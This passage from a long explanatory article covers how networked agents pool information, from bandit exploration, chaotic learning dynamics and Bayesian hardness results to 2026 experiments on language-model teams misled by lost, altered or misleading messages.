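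The effect was strongest for small groups that collected little data per round on nearly equal options. Robots on a short mission may well meet these conditions, but the designer would need to check before relying on lost messages to help. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that there are better remedies than withholding data, such as having agents keep exploring both options. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, rings did better than fully connected groups when agents rarely explored, but worse when agents explored often. Zollman showed in 2010 that stronger initial opinions can protect a group in the same way as fewer links, because they keep some members testing an unpopular option for longer. If opinions are strong and links are few, though, the disagreement may never end.

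People may also deliberately explore less when they can rely on others. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) models agents who can either experiment or wait to see others' results, and finds that better connections spread knowledge more effectively but reduce how much of it the agents produce. Intermittent communication may let agents share knowledge and still produce it. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* cites Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, who found that it can outperform constant interaction because it restores independent exploration.

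### Shared experience that goes out of date

In a bandit problem, an option usually keeps the same average payoff. But reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error what to do in each situation, often work together on tasks where an action's payoff depends on what their teammates do. Many store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Each entry records a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed. Agents can learn from entries that others share, as Tan's hunters did with whole episodes.

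But entries can become misleading as teammates learn. Suppose two robots get a reward of 1 if they go through the same door, left or right, and 0 otherwise. Robot A has 800 shared entries from when robot B went left 80 percent of the time, and 200 from after B switched to going right 80 percent of the time. If A went left and right equally often in each set, the average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for going left and 0.32 for going right. Robot A therefore goes left, although this now succeeds only 20 percent of the time. It will switch to going right only when it has more than 800 entries from after B's switch.

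Each old entry was accurate when recorded, so neither checksums nor labels of origin would reveal a problem. Taking the union of everyone's experience, which worked well for observations of a fixed world, would keep the outdated entries forever. Agents can date entries and discard old ones, but then they have less data to learn from, and a delayed message may be out of date when it arrives. The robots have this problem even though they share a goal, and learners with conflicting goals may never settle.

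Sharing accurate information too early can also hurt a team. In Naghizadeh and colleagues' analysis, one agent knows the state of the world and can report it to a second agent that is still learning how to respond. Suppose the second agent sees the state correctly 60 percent of the time, and its untrained policy picks the right action for what it sees only 27 percent of the time. Without a report, it acts correctly in 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.73 = 45 percent of cases, because its two kinds of error sometimes cancel. With an accurate report, it acts correctly in only 27 percent. Such a team may do better if it starts sharing after the second agent's policy has improved. If the policy is already better than chance, sharing helps immediately and can improve both agents' learning.

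In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025) tested how much sharing helps agents when their environment changes. They trained groups on three simulated tasks, then disturbed the environment, for example by adding walls or removing resources. The table shows how much of its earlier reward each group kept under the largest disturbances, averaged over eight runs.

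| What the agents send | River cleaning | Apple harvest | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 25% | 27% |
| Entries with the most surprising rewards | 21% | 38% | 35% |
| Symbols chosen to reduce the group's surprise | 27% | 36% | 34% |

Standard deviations across runs ranged from 5 to 17 percentage points, so small differences mean little. In river cleaning, the group that sent symbols had also earned about three times as much as the silent group before the disturbance. These results show the benefit of working links, but not what happens if links fail after training. The silent groups had learned to do without messages, and a team that has learned to rely on them might do worse.

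Pina and De Silva, in *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction* (2025), made a team member fail during training. Four agents had to cut down 12 trees, each of which needed one to four agents working at once. After 500,000 steps, one agent began to act at random. When it recovered at step 800,000, all the teams improved again, and those that exchanged messages improved faster. When it never recovered, rewards stayed low with or without messages.

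Pina and De Silva suggest that the faulty agent's messages confused the others, but the silent teams had the same problem. The task itself may explain much of it, because if all four tree types are equally common, a quarter of the trees need every agent, including the faulty one. When a further test also scrambled all the messages, one of the communicating teams could still learn the task if the faulty agent recovered, probably because its agents relied mostly on their own observations and on training that pooled all the agents' data.

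### Measuring path dependence with parallel runs

You can't tell from a single run whether a group reached its conclusion because of the evidence or because of early luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to measure this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

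All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads, so any differences in what became popular came from chance and from visitors' influence on one another. The researchers calculated each song's share of downloads in every world, then averaged the difference in that share across all pairs of worlds. By this measure, success was less predictable when people could see the download counts, and even less predictable when the site listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th among those visitors came first in one world and 40th in another.

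A designer can use the same method on a simulated team, and can also separate the network's effect from luck in the trials. In their 2023 proof, Banihashem and colleagues imagine a tape that lists in advance the results of each option's first trial, second trial and so on. If the designer reruns the same tape and changes only which messages get lost, any differences between runs come from the network. In the drone example, two such runs reach different decisions 47 percent of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). To measure the luck in the trials, the designer can run many different tapes with perfect delivery. Eight runs, as in the Music Lab, give only a rough estimate, and studying rare outcomes requires many more.

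## Chaos and the limits of computation

The parallel runs at the end of the previous section differ because of chance, either in the trials or in the network. But even when every agent follows a fixed rule and every message arrives, a group can be hard to forecast for three reasons. In a chaotic group, tiny errors in the forecaster's information grow until the forecast is useless. For some learning rules, no general procedure can determine where play will go, even given the exact starting state. For ideal Bayesian agents, an answer always exists but may take too long to compute. Lost messages make some of these problems worse and, in a few cases, milder.

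### Errors that grow

A system has sensitive dependence on its starting point if two runs that begin almost identically move apart exponentially fast. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures the average rate. While the error is small, it grows roughly as

error after t rounds ≈ initial error × e^(λt).

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the probability that an agent picks a certain action, and can tolerate an error of 0.1. The forecast is then useful for about (1/λ) × ln(0.1 / initial error) rounds. If errors double every 10 rounds (λ = 0.069), this gives:

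| Initial error | Rounds until the error reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One thousandth | 66 |
| One millionth | 166 |
| One billionth | 266 |
| One trillionth | 365 |

Each thousandfold increase in the precision of the initial measurement extends the forecast by 100 rounds. Forecasting 1,000 rounds would require an initial error below 10⁻³¹.

This rules out using imperfect measurements to forecast a chaotic group's exact path far ahead. Repeated averaging isn't chaotic, so the limit doesn't apply to it. If every starting value is off by at most 0.1 and the same messages arrive, every later average is also off by at most 0.1.

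A designer who has the agents' code and all their inputs can simulate even a chaotic network exactly by running a copy on the same type of hardware. The copy makes the same rounding errors, so it follows the same path. Weather forecasters can't copy the atmosphere this way. But the copy must also receive the same messages as the real network. If the real network loses a message that the copy receives, and this shifts a probability by 0.001, the forecast fails about 66 rounds later, however precisely the designer knew the starting state.

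### Two learners in a complicated game

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked how often learning becomes chaotic. They simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who each choose among 50 moves. The payoffs are random numbers that stay fixed during play. Alice keeps a score Q for each move and updates it in every round:

Q_new = (1 − α) × Q_old + the move's average payoff against Bob's current strategy.

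She then plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), and Bob does the same with his own payoffs. The parameter α sets how quickly the players forget. At α = 0.01, a payoff from 100 rounds ago still has 37 percent of its original weight. The parameter β sets how strongly they favour moves with high scores. Each update uses average payoffs, which approximates players who play many rounds between updates. The process therefore has no randomness once the payoffs are fixed.

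A third parameter, Γ, describes how the two players' payoffs are related. At Γ = −1, whatever Alice wins Bob loses, and at Γ = 0 their payoffs are unrelated. Learning usually settled when Γ was near −1 and the players forgot quickly. When Γ was near 0 and they had long memories, their strategies usually went round a cycle or became chaotic. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, also covered players with shared interests. The typical outcomes are:

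| Players' payoffs | Quick forgetting | Long memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One stable outcome | Mostly chaos |
| Unrelated | One stable outcome | Often cycles or chaos |
| Aligned | One stable outcome | Several stable outcomes, depending on the start |

Two players whose interests are exactly opposed are an exception to the first row, since they settle if they forget at all. The last row is the most relevant to a robot team with a common goal. The team may well settle, but the designer can predict where only by knowing the starting point, much as with lock-in. Settling may also take a long time. Sanders and colleagues saw runs that looked chaotic for a long period and then suddenly settled on a stable outcome, especially when memories were long and payoffs only weakly aligned. A short mission might end before the team settles.

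In the chaotic cases, the group does not reach a conclusion, in the sense of settling on a policy. In one of Galla and Farmer's runs, the probability of a move sometimes fell as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rose again in a burst. An observer could still try to forecast the next round by finding a similar past moment and looking at what followed. Whether this works depends on the dimension of the chaos, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. Finding a past moment that matches within 10 percent on each quantity takes on the order of 100 observations for two quantities and 10²⁰ for twenty. Galla and Farmer conjecture that in some games every learning algorithm would lead to such high-dimensional chaos, so that switching to a better algorithm wouldn't help.

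However, they also show that a designer can forecast the type of behaviour in advance. For a given Γ, when α and β are small, only the ratio α/β matters, so the designer can estimate Γ and α/β and look up whether learning is likely to settle. This works best for games with many moves. Near the boundary between settling and not settling, games with the same parameters can behave differently.

A designer could also make learning settle by raising α/β, but as the ratio grows, the players come to choose all moves about equally often. Their behaviour is then predictable because they have learned very little.

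### More players, and networks

Sanders and colleagues found that adding players makes chaos more common. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, they calculated that p players settle only if

α/β > √(e × (p − 1)),

where e is 2.718 and β is rescaled for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. When payoffs are opposed, the unstable region also grows without limit as players are added.

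Sanders and colleagues could test the theory only on small games, because the payoff tables grow so fast. Ten players with ten moves each would need 100 billion random numbers. With two players and 50 moves, the simulations agreed well with the theory. With five players and four moves, the theory overstated how much forgetting the players needed. The researchers classified a run as chaotic if it hadn't settled or begun to cycle after 500,000 steps, so they may have counted some very slow runs as chaotic.

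In these games every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, instead studied agents that play a separate two-player game with each neighbour. Stability then depends on how many neighbours each agent has, not on the size of the group. Solving their condition for unrelated payoffs gives the same threshold as before, with the number of neighbours in place of p − 1. The threshold is 2.3 for agents in a ring, who have two neighbours each, regardless of the ring's size. It is 11.5 for 50 agents who all play one another.

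Their simulations with finite games showed the same pattern. Adding agents to a ring did not affect whether learning settled, while adding agents to a fully connected network made learning less likely to settle at low exploration rates. This result assumes that all agents have the same number of neighbours.

The links in this model stand for effects on payoffs, so communication failures do not calm a group by leaving each agent with fewer neighbours. If two robots compete for the same charging station, each still affects the other when their radios fail. Lost messages only make it harder for each robot to see what the other is doing.

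### Averages that stay predictable

Agents with closely aligned interests can become chaotic too. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) studied large populations that repeatedly choose between two resources, each of which gets slower as more agents use it. They proved that the population settles if all agents learn slowly enough. If all learn fast enough, it becomes chaotic, unless the two resources are equally slow at every level of use.

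Suppose a large fleet of drones shares two radio channels, and delays are equal when 30 percent of drones use channel 1. Let x be the share on channel 1. After each round, every drone lowers its log odds of choosing channel 1 by

a × (x − 0.3),

where a is the learning rate. If all drones start with a 40 percent chance of choosing channel 1 and a = 5, the share goes from 40 to 29 to 30 percent and stays there. If a = 25, it goes from 40 to 5 to 96 percent and then to almost zero, because the drones overreact to every imbalance. It ends up repeating a cycle of six rounds with shares of about 0, 0, 84, 0, 1 and 95 percent. The equilibrium at 30 percent is stable only if a is below 9.5.

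These six shares average 30 percent, and this follows from the learning rule. The log odds after many rounds equal the starting log odds minus *a* times the sum of all the imbalances (x − 0.3). The log odds stay within fixed limits because the drones always turn back from an overcrowded channel. The sum of the imbalances therefore stays within limits too, so the average imbalance shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the long-run average share is the equilibrium share for any mix of learning rates and starting beliefs, even when the population is chaotic. A designer can therefore predict the average load on each channel almost exactly, even without being able to predict which channel will be crowded in round 5,000.

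A group can do badly even when its average is correct. In the six-round cycle, the drones' average delay is over 80 percent higher than at equilibrium because most of them use the same channel at once. The result also doesn't extend to individual agents, since drones that learn at different rates can have long-run averages that differ from one another and from the equilibrium.

Lost messages can help the fleet settle. If each drone misses 30 percent of the delay reports and keeps its old odds when it does, the fleet as a whole reacts 70 percent as strongly. The limit on a then rises from 9.5 to 13.6, so a fleet with a = 12 would settle at this rate of loss but not with perfect links.

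The word "chaos" also covers a wide range of behaviour. The proof uses Li and Yorke's definition, which requires an uncountable set of starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and separating again. A one-dimensional rule with a six-round cycle always meets this definition, so the drones with a = 25 are formally chaotic. Yet a fleet that starts at 40 percent settles into an easily predicted cycle. The designer therefore cannot tell from a proof of chaos in this sense how many starting points are unpredictable.

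### A game that can run any program

In a chaotic system, knowing the starting state more precisely always improves the forecast a little. For some learning systems, even perfect knowledge of the starting state is not enough to predict what they will do. The classic example of such a limit is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

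Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, carried this over to learning. They used the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of the drones' rule. If xᵢ is the probability of action i and A is the table of payoffs, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

The first term in the brackets is the payoff of action i against the current strategy and the second is the average payoff, so actions that do better than average become more common. The construction has three steps:

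1. It starts from equations that other mathematicians had developed in research on fluids, which describe a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere. The starting position encodes a program and its input. The point enters a particular region if and only if the program finishes with a particular output.
2. Andrade and colleagues extend these equations to the space around the sphere, so that nearby points move towards it, and shift everything so that all coordinates are positive.
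3. Equations of this form resemble those for competing animal populations. An earlier theorem converts them exactly into the replicator dynamic for some table of payoffs.

The theorem in the last step comes from *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021), which shows that the replicator dynamic can approximate essentially any smooth system as closely as one likes. One of the paper's examples is the Lorenz system, the standard illustration of the butterfly effect.

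A general method for determining whether learning in this game reaches a given region would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Whether play ever gets close to an equilibrium is a question of the same kind. A forecaster who simulates the game will eventually see play reach the region if it ever does. But if it hasn't after a million rounds, they have no general way to determine whether it will.

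The result rules out only a general method for all cases, and Andrade and colleagues note that the question may be decidable for specific games. It is easy to answer for the drones with a small learning rate, which always settle at 30 percent. The game in the proof is also far from anything an engineer would build. Andrade and colleagues show that about 10¹⁷ actions are enough to construct it, though they describe this bound as probably loose.

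A deadline also removes the difficulty. The designer can find out whether a robot team will reach some state within 200 steps by simulating 200 steps. A real computer also has finite memory, so a program with no outside input must eventually repeat an earlier state, after which nothing new can happen. One could in principle wait for this repetition, but it may take far too long, because just ten 64-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible combinations.

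Most software agents learn in separate rounds, which is harder to analyse. Andrade and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights, the round-by-round version of the replicator dynamic, can simulate any computation up to a chosen number of steps if the learning rate is small enough. They left open whether it can simulate computations of unlimited length, because the errors in their approximation grow with time.

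The proof requires exact probabilities because the imitated computer stores its whole memory in them. Random message losses would disturb these values and corrupt the memory, so the proof doesn't carry over to a team with unreliable links. The designer of such a team would instead ask how likely play is to reach the region.

### The cost of perfect Bayesian reasoning

In the model of Hązła and colleagues described earlier, agents repeatedly tell their neighbours which of two answers they favour. The first exchange is easy to interpret, because each announcement reveals a neighbour's private signal and an agent can add up the log-likelihood ratios. After that, different announcements start to depend on the same signals, and a fully Bayesian agent has to work out which signals they share.

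Suppose three scouts look for a target that is equally likely to be in the north or the south. Each scout's sensor reads "north" with probability 0.5 if the target is in the north and 0.2 if it is in the south. Relay 1 receives reports from scouts 1 and 2, relay 2 receives reports from scouts 2 and 3, and neither relay has a sensor. Under Bayes' rule, a relay announces "north" if at least one of its scouts reports "north". A base station receives only the relays' announcements, and both are "north".

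Both relays may be relying on scout 2. If the base ignores this and treats their announcements as independent, it puts the probability of "north" at 81 percent. The base can instead go through all eight combinations of readings and keep the five that fit what it heard. These have a total probability of 0.625 if the target is in the north and 0.232 if it is in the south, so the correct probability of "north" is 73 percent.

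With 50 scouts there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Simple layouts like this one have shortcuts, but *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) showed that no shortcut is likely to work for every network. The paper used the same kind of layout, with many scouts and a relay for each of many pairs. If every relay announces "north", at least one scout in every pair must have read "north". The base's belief should then depend on the smallest number of "north" readings that could explain all the announcements. Finding that number is a version of the vertex cover problem, one of thousands of equivalent problems, called NP-complete, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

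For longer exchanges, Hązła and colleagues proved in 2018 that the agents' task is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. These problems include questions with long chains of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, there is a further choice…". Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems have no efficient solution, which would mean that the agents' task has none either.

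Even approximating the correct belief is PSPACE-hard. In some specially constructed networks, the correct belief is very close to either 0 or 1, and telling which is as hard as that. An agent may therefore have overwhelming evidence for one answer but be unable to work out which answer it is.

Their own general method keeps a list of every combination of signals that fits what an agent has heard. Its running time contains the factor 2^(2n−1) for n agents with two possible signals each. This is about 500,000 for 10 agents and 6 × 10²⁹ for 50. But some networks are much easier:

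- In a transitive network, an agent directly hears everyone who influences its neighbours. It can then work out separately which signals each neighbour might have received.
- If only a fixed number of agents can influence any one agent, even indirectly, the calculation stays manageable however large the network is.
- If signals are Gaussian and agents announce their exact beliefs, the work grows only as a power of the number of agents.

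If the base station also heard all three scouts directly, the network would be transitive, and the base could add up their readings and ignore the relays. But if scout 2's message reaches the relays and not the base, the base must again infer that reading from what the relays announce. Lost messages also increase the number of cases to check. If each of the four messages from scouts to relays may have been lost, the base has to consider 16 delivery patterns for each of the eight combinations of readings, or 128 cases instead of eight.

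These hardness results concern the worst case. The 2017 proof uses specially built networks and signals that occur with exponentially small probability, and Hązła and colleagues left open whether typical cases are hard. Even in hard cases, a designer may be able to forecast accuracy without calculating anyone's beliefs. Hązła and colleagues cite a theorem by Mossel, Sly and Tamuz that, in networks with two-way links and under mild conditions on the signals, the probability that the agents agree on the wrong answer approaches zero as the group grows.

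Agents that can't do the calculation follow simpler rules, such as weighted averaging. If each agent can run its rule quickly, a designer can simulate the group quickly too. Simulating 50 agents for 200 rounds takes 10,000 updates. Computational hardness therefore limits how closely agents can approach ideal reasoning, but a designer can still simulate the agents they have built if they know the signals and which messages arrived.

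### Rational agents that cannot learn to predict each other

The agents also have to predict one another's actions, since each one's best action may depend on what the others will do. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2007) describes a result that Foster and Young published in 2001. Rational players who start out uncertain enough about one another's payoffs cannot learn to predict one another's behaviour, even if they repeat the game forever.

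Young attributes the difficulty to a feedback loop, in which learning about another agent changes how that agent behaves. Suppose a guard robot and an intruder each choose between two doors. The guard wants to pick the same door as the intruder, and the intruder wants to avoid the guard. If past behaviour leads the guard to expect the intruder at the left door, the guard goes left. An intruder who anticipates this goes right, and the guard's forecast fails because the guard acted on it. More data doesn't solve this, because the intruder is learning from the same history.

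The theorem leaves open whether someone outside the game could predict it. The guard can't see the intruder's payoffs or reasoning, but a designer who built both robots for a training exercise can see them and could simulate the robots together. Robots whose designer has told them about their common goal also have much less to be uncertain about. The theorem is a more serious obstacle when agents belong to different owners who keep their goals private, because there may then be nobody who knows all the payoffs. Reliable communication alone would not remove this obstacle, since a rational intruder has no reason to tell the guard the truth.

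## Teams of language models when messages go wrong

Designers can simulate agents whose update rules they wrote, but nobody writes such a rule for a team of language models. Each agent receives the other agents' messages as text, and how much weight it gives them relative to its own evidence depends on its training, its instructions and the wording of the messages. Designers have to find this out by experiment.

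### Pooling without a fixed rule

Weighted averaging gives a number the same weight whatever words surround it, but language models may not. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, gave teams of four agents facts about three options and passed notes of their discussion to a final decision-maker. Each note named the agents who held the fact it recorded. In one arrangement, the researchers gave each useful fact to only one agent and each misleading fact to all four. Removing the names, or shuffling them among the notes, raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points. Since the researchers had supplied the misleading facts, four names on a note did not mean four observations. The decision-maker was in effect double counting, although each fact appeared in the notes only once.

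Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same messages can lead to different answers. Many experimenters turn most of this randomness off, but answers can still change from round to round as agents read one another's reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem. After an exchange they answer 13, 17 and 13, so the majority moves from the wrong answer to the right one. On 100 general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed one answer after seeing those of others, while Llama 3.1-8B, a small and weaker model, changed 64 and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent.

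Text can also lose content in transit and still read normally, and sometimes the sender leaves the content out. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested agents in which one knew an error code and the other held a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With at most 64 tokens of messages, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code sent it before the other replied. They answered 74 correctly when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code. A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 correctly.

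Agents can lose as much information by sending only their opinions as by sending half a report. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew what the product was like. The Qwen models got all 60 answers right when the agents sent the specifications, but when the agents sent only their probabilities that the two matched, the best way of combining these gave 44 correct answers. This is the same problem as with Alice's and Bob's random bits, and no improvement in the network would solve it.

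### Injecting faults into working teams

Zhou and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of communication faults described earlier, also measured what such faults do. They used fault injection, which means deliberately dropping, delaying or altering messages to see what follows. Their teams worked on 100 tasks in online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. Each team had a worker that gathered evidence, in one of three workflows:

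- Sequential: a planner instructs the worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that makes the final decision.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the evidence and makes the decision.
- Flat: the team works like the sequential one, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the final agent.

The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. In the main experiment, every team did every task three times without a fault and three times with each of six faults, which makes 18,900 runs. In one fault, a request was lost. The other five affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent: the message was lost, late, outdated, incomplete or altered. Of 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 took effect. Further experiments brought the total to more than 29,000 runs.

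The team failed its task in 80.2 percent of the 15,882 runs. Some of these tasks would have failed even without a fault, so Zhou and colleagues also did a separate count of only the tasks that the same team had completed when there was no fault. With a fault, sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97 percent of these tasks, and flat teams failed between 37 and 62 percent, depending on the model.

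A failure is silent if the team carries on after the fault with no immediate sign of trouble and fails later. Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 were silent, or 20.7 percent. The rate depended strongly on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence with content missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with content altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated copy of the evidence | 10.0% |
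| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence, or a missed deadline | 0% |

When a whole message is missing, the next agent has nothing to work on and the program detects the failure, but an agent that receives part of a message works on what is left. An operator who counts timeouts and error messages will therefore overlook most failures in which only part of a message is lost.

### Why a second route helps

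Across all the faults, flat teams completed 53.0 percent of tasks, sequential teams 3.3 percent and hierarchical teams 3.2 percent. Flat teams did better because an extra link gave the worker's evidence a second route to the final agent, and the researchers damaged only one route. When the evidence was lost on the way to the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential team's. When the fault occurred before the worker had sent its evidence, the difference was less than one percentage point, because both routes depended on the same missing information.

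The gap between 53 and 3 percent therefore depends on the choice of faults, since five of the six affected the one point where a second route can help. The gap should be smaller in a network that loses requests as often as evidence. The second route must also fail independently of the first. If each route independently loses 30 percent of its messages, both copies of a message are lost only 9 percent of the time, but if both routes use the same antenna and it breaks, the second adds nothing. In a smaller test with 18 runs per condition, flat teams succeeded in every run when their direct link was intact and in none when the fault also affected that link.

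Information can also come back later. The table shows how often DeepSeek teams completed the shop administration tasks after losing a message at different stages:

| Workflow | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks the worker looks up pages repeatedly, so it may see the information again after an observation is lost. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs with a lost observation in sequential and hierarchical teams. In 82 runs the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. The worker has stopped looking up pages by the time it hands over its evidence, so nothing replaces that message if it is lost. In the forum, software and office tasks, where agents had no second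 chance to see the information, no team recovered from a lost request or observation.

The workflow mattered more than the model because a model can't use evidence that never arrived, however well it reasons. In 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3 to 27.0 percent. The comparison covers only three models in fixed workflows. Agents that could notice and request missing evidence might gain more from a better model.

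The second route does little against silent failures. Sequential teams failed silently in 17.6 percent of runs and flat teams in 16.6 percent. Flat teams failed much less often overall, so about half of their failures were silent. Checking the evidence against a list of what it should contain, and fetching it again if something was missing, raised success from 56 to 100 percent in one test with incomplete messages. Resending did the same for lost messages. Neither remedy worked on the other kind of fault, and forwarding another copy of altered evidence only repeated the error.

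### When the task fails but the answer is right

Zhou and colleagues measured whether teams completed their tasks, not whether a fault changed their conclusion, so the figure of 80.2 percent is not the probability that a damaged message changes a team's answer. In one forum task, the worker's message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it anyway. The team's answer was still correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evaluation required the evidence. Conversely, flat teams in a follow-up test completed every task despite the faults, although in 97.2 percent of runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence along the way.

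One can measure that by giving an agent the same question with and without a message and comparing its answers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for pairs of agents in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. The first agent drafts an answer, and the second receives the draft along with its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database. The questions came from five sets covering database queries, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. The receiving agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-plus.

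In 2,667 cases, the receiver answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the draft. Seeing the draft changed 297 of these answers (11.1 percent) from right to wrong. The rate was 32 percent in the worst combination of model and questions. The 2,667 cases include some in which the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone should be higher. The researchers examined 82 of the overturned answers, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the draft's answer.

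Several remedies failed. Receivers followed wrong drafts about as often when the researchers labelled the drafts "unverified tool output". An instruction to put the evidence first did not help, and neither did letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft. The draft's conclusion accounted for much of its influence. When the researchers reversed the conclusion but kept the format and citations, accuracy moved with the conclusion in all 11 combinations they tested.

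These results also show how a lost message would affect accuracy, provided the receiver carries on without it. Removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points on three sets of questions, while removing a right one lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4. Removing drafts therefore raises overall accuracy only if enough of them are wrong: at least about two-thirds for database queries, and 94 percent for one set of multi-step questions. A network that loses drafts whether they are right or wrong will usually make such a pair less accurate, even though some losses protect a correct answer.

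### Agreement that few members hold privately

A whole group can abandon a correct view in the same way. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 workplace scenarios, such as a bank officer's review of an unusual transfer. Four agents each had to approve the case, block it or send it for further review. They first decided privately, then decided again after reading comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong choice without stating any vote. In a third condition, each agent also saw the other three agents' private decisions. The table gives results for five of the nine models.

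| Model | Right in private | Right after the comments | Groups that turned from right to wrong | Right after seeing private decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 78.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.9% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 13.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 43.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 47.3% | 77.1% |

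A group counts as turned if at least three of its members were right in private and at most one was right after the comments. All nine models became less accurate, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. Neutral comments affected most of them much less. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, was right 72.8 percent of the time after neutral comments, but only 26.1 percent after colleagues openly recommended the wrong choice.

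For every model, agents misjudged their colleagues' private majority in more than half of cases. The name "phantom consensus" suggests that this is why agents give in, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemini-3.5-Flash misjudged the majority 77 percent of the time and lost 16 points of accuracy, while Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged it 56 percent of the time and lost 48 points. All four agents read the same scripted comments instead of talking to one another, so the experiment measures how a group responds to misleading messages, not how often a real discussion produces them.

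Sheshanarayana and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' private first judgments. Gong and colleagues found that answering first does not stop an agent from following a wrong draft later, so keeping these judgments helps only if something uses them. An ordinary program could count them, or the agents could exchange them before discussing anything. If the exchanged judgments get lost but the comments arrive, the group is again in the situation described in the table's third column.

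### Whether agents agree at all

In the teams described so far, either one agent decided or the researchers counted the agents' answers. Agents that have to settle on an answer themselves may fail to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers and only had to agree on one. In every round, each agent saw all the others' proposals and reasons, made a new proposal, and voted to stop or continue. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

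Teams of language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6 percent of 600 runs in which every message arrived and no agent was malicious. Teams using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and teams using Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Success fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Most failed runs never reached agreement, and agreement on an invalid number was rare. Mentioning in the instructions that malicious agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

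If every agent followed a fixed rule, such as adopting the lowest number it had seen, they would all agree after one round. Language models can easily follow such a rule, but these weren't given one, so each tried to guess where the others were heading. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the larger did four times as well, so current leading models may agree far more often. The experiment still shows that a designer can't assume agents will agree just because they are cooperative and the network is perfect.

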